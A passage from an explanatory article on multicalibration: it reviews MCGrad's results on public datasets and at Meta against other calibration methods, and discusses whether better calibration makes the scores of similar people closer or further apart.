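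Tax and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with MCGrad. They tried to improve a logistic regression model on each of 11 public datasets, which had between 11,079 and about 3.2 million records. They measured the worst error both on a short list of named groups and on a very large collection of groups they generated by combining features. DFMC, in the table below, is another recent method based on decision trees.

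| Method | Received the named groups | Average reduction, named groups | Average reduction, large collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | No | 54% | 56.1% |
| DFMC | Yes | 51% | 11.9% |
| Original algorithm | Yes | 36% | 1.4% |
| Isotonic regression | No | 16% | 9.6% |

The two methods that received a list of groups protected those groups fairly well but hardly protected others, which is good evidence that the choice of C matters. MCGrad did about as well on the listed groups without the list, which suggests that a regulator may not need to name every group she cares about. However, MCGrad had access to the features that define those groups, so this result does not show how well it would work if race had not been recorded.

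The percentages should be read carefully because Tax and colleagues measure the strength of the evidence that scores are wrong as well as the size of the error. Suppose everyone in a group has a score of 0.5 and the scores are off by 1 percentage point. That error counts as 2 units in a group of 10,000 people and 20 units in a group of a million. The average therefore gives more weight to small errors in large datasets.

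Tax and colleagues say their results contradict Hansen and colleagues' finding that isotonic regression is often competitive with multicalibration, but the two studies are easier to reconcile than that suggests. MCGrad reduced the error by only 2.8% on the medical survey and 4% on a dataset of credit card clients, both of which Hansen and colleagues also used. Its largest reduction, 93%, came on employment data with over three million records. On small tables of personal data, there may be little error to fix, or too little data to fix it with.

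*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) still cites the result that ordinary calibration methods can beat dedicated multicalibration algorithms on some tasks. It attributes part of the difficulty to the algorithms' repeated rounding of scores to a limited set of values. It also describes how multicalibration has become a general tool with uses beyond fairness, such as keeping predictions reliable when the population changes.

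### Results at Meta

Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models, where it makes more than a million predictions per second. Tax and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, believe this is the largest use of multicalibration so far. They report results for 147 of the models and ran live experiments on 27 of those. MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard correction that ignores groups, on 24 of the 27.

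For the other 120 models, the researchers compared predictions with and without MCGrad. Overall calibration error fell for 86% of the models, and log loss, which measures prediction error and heavily penalises confident mistakes, fell for 88.7%. In a second round with 65 models, the figures were 86% and 80.3%. Some models got worse, and in the second round calibration error rose by at least 26% for about a tenth of the models. The researchers looked into a sample of the worst cases from the first round and blamed most of them on mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data.

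These figures show that multicalibration can run at a very large scale and usually improves predictions. They don't show how much it helped any group, because the published results for Meta's models cover each model's users as a whole. Tax and colleagues also found that engineers cared about multicalibration but wouldn't accept worse predictions to get it. Meta's experience is therefore weak evidence about whether a company would adopt a fairness guarantee that had drawbacks for its business.

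### Better calibration and similar treatment

Neither Hansen and colleagues nor Tax and colleagues measured whether similar people received more similar scores after the corrections. They tested calibration and prediction quality, and improving either can move similar people's scores closer together or further apart.

Suppose two renters, aged 40 and 41, have otherwise identical files and both score 0.60. The algorithm finds that renters over 40 with this score repay 66% of the time, so it raises the older applicant's score to 0.66 and leaves the younger one's alone. The scores are now better calibrated. But if the regulator's metric puts the two applicants 0.01 apart, the corrected scores violate the Lipschitz condition, which the original scores satisfied. Any method that corrects scores on one side of a cut-off can create gaps like this.

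The same kind of correction can also remove a gap between similar people. If a lender had scored renters over 40 at 0.54 and slightly younger renters at 0.60, although both groups repay 60% of the time, the correction would raise the older renters' score to 0.60.

Even without a complete metric, researchers could find out which effect is more common. They could take pairs of people whom a panel has judged alike, such as the defendants in Shah's study, and compare the gap between each pair's scores before and after multicalibration.
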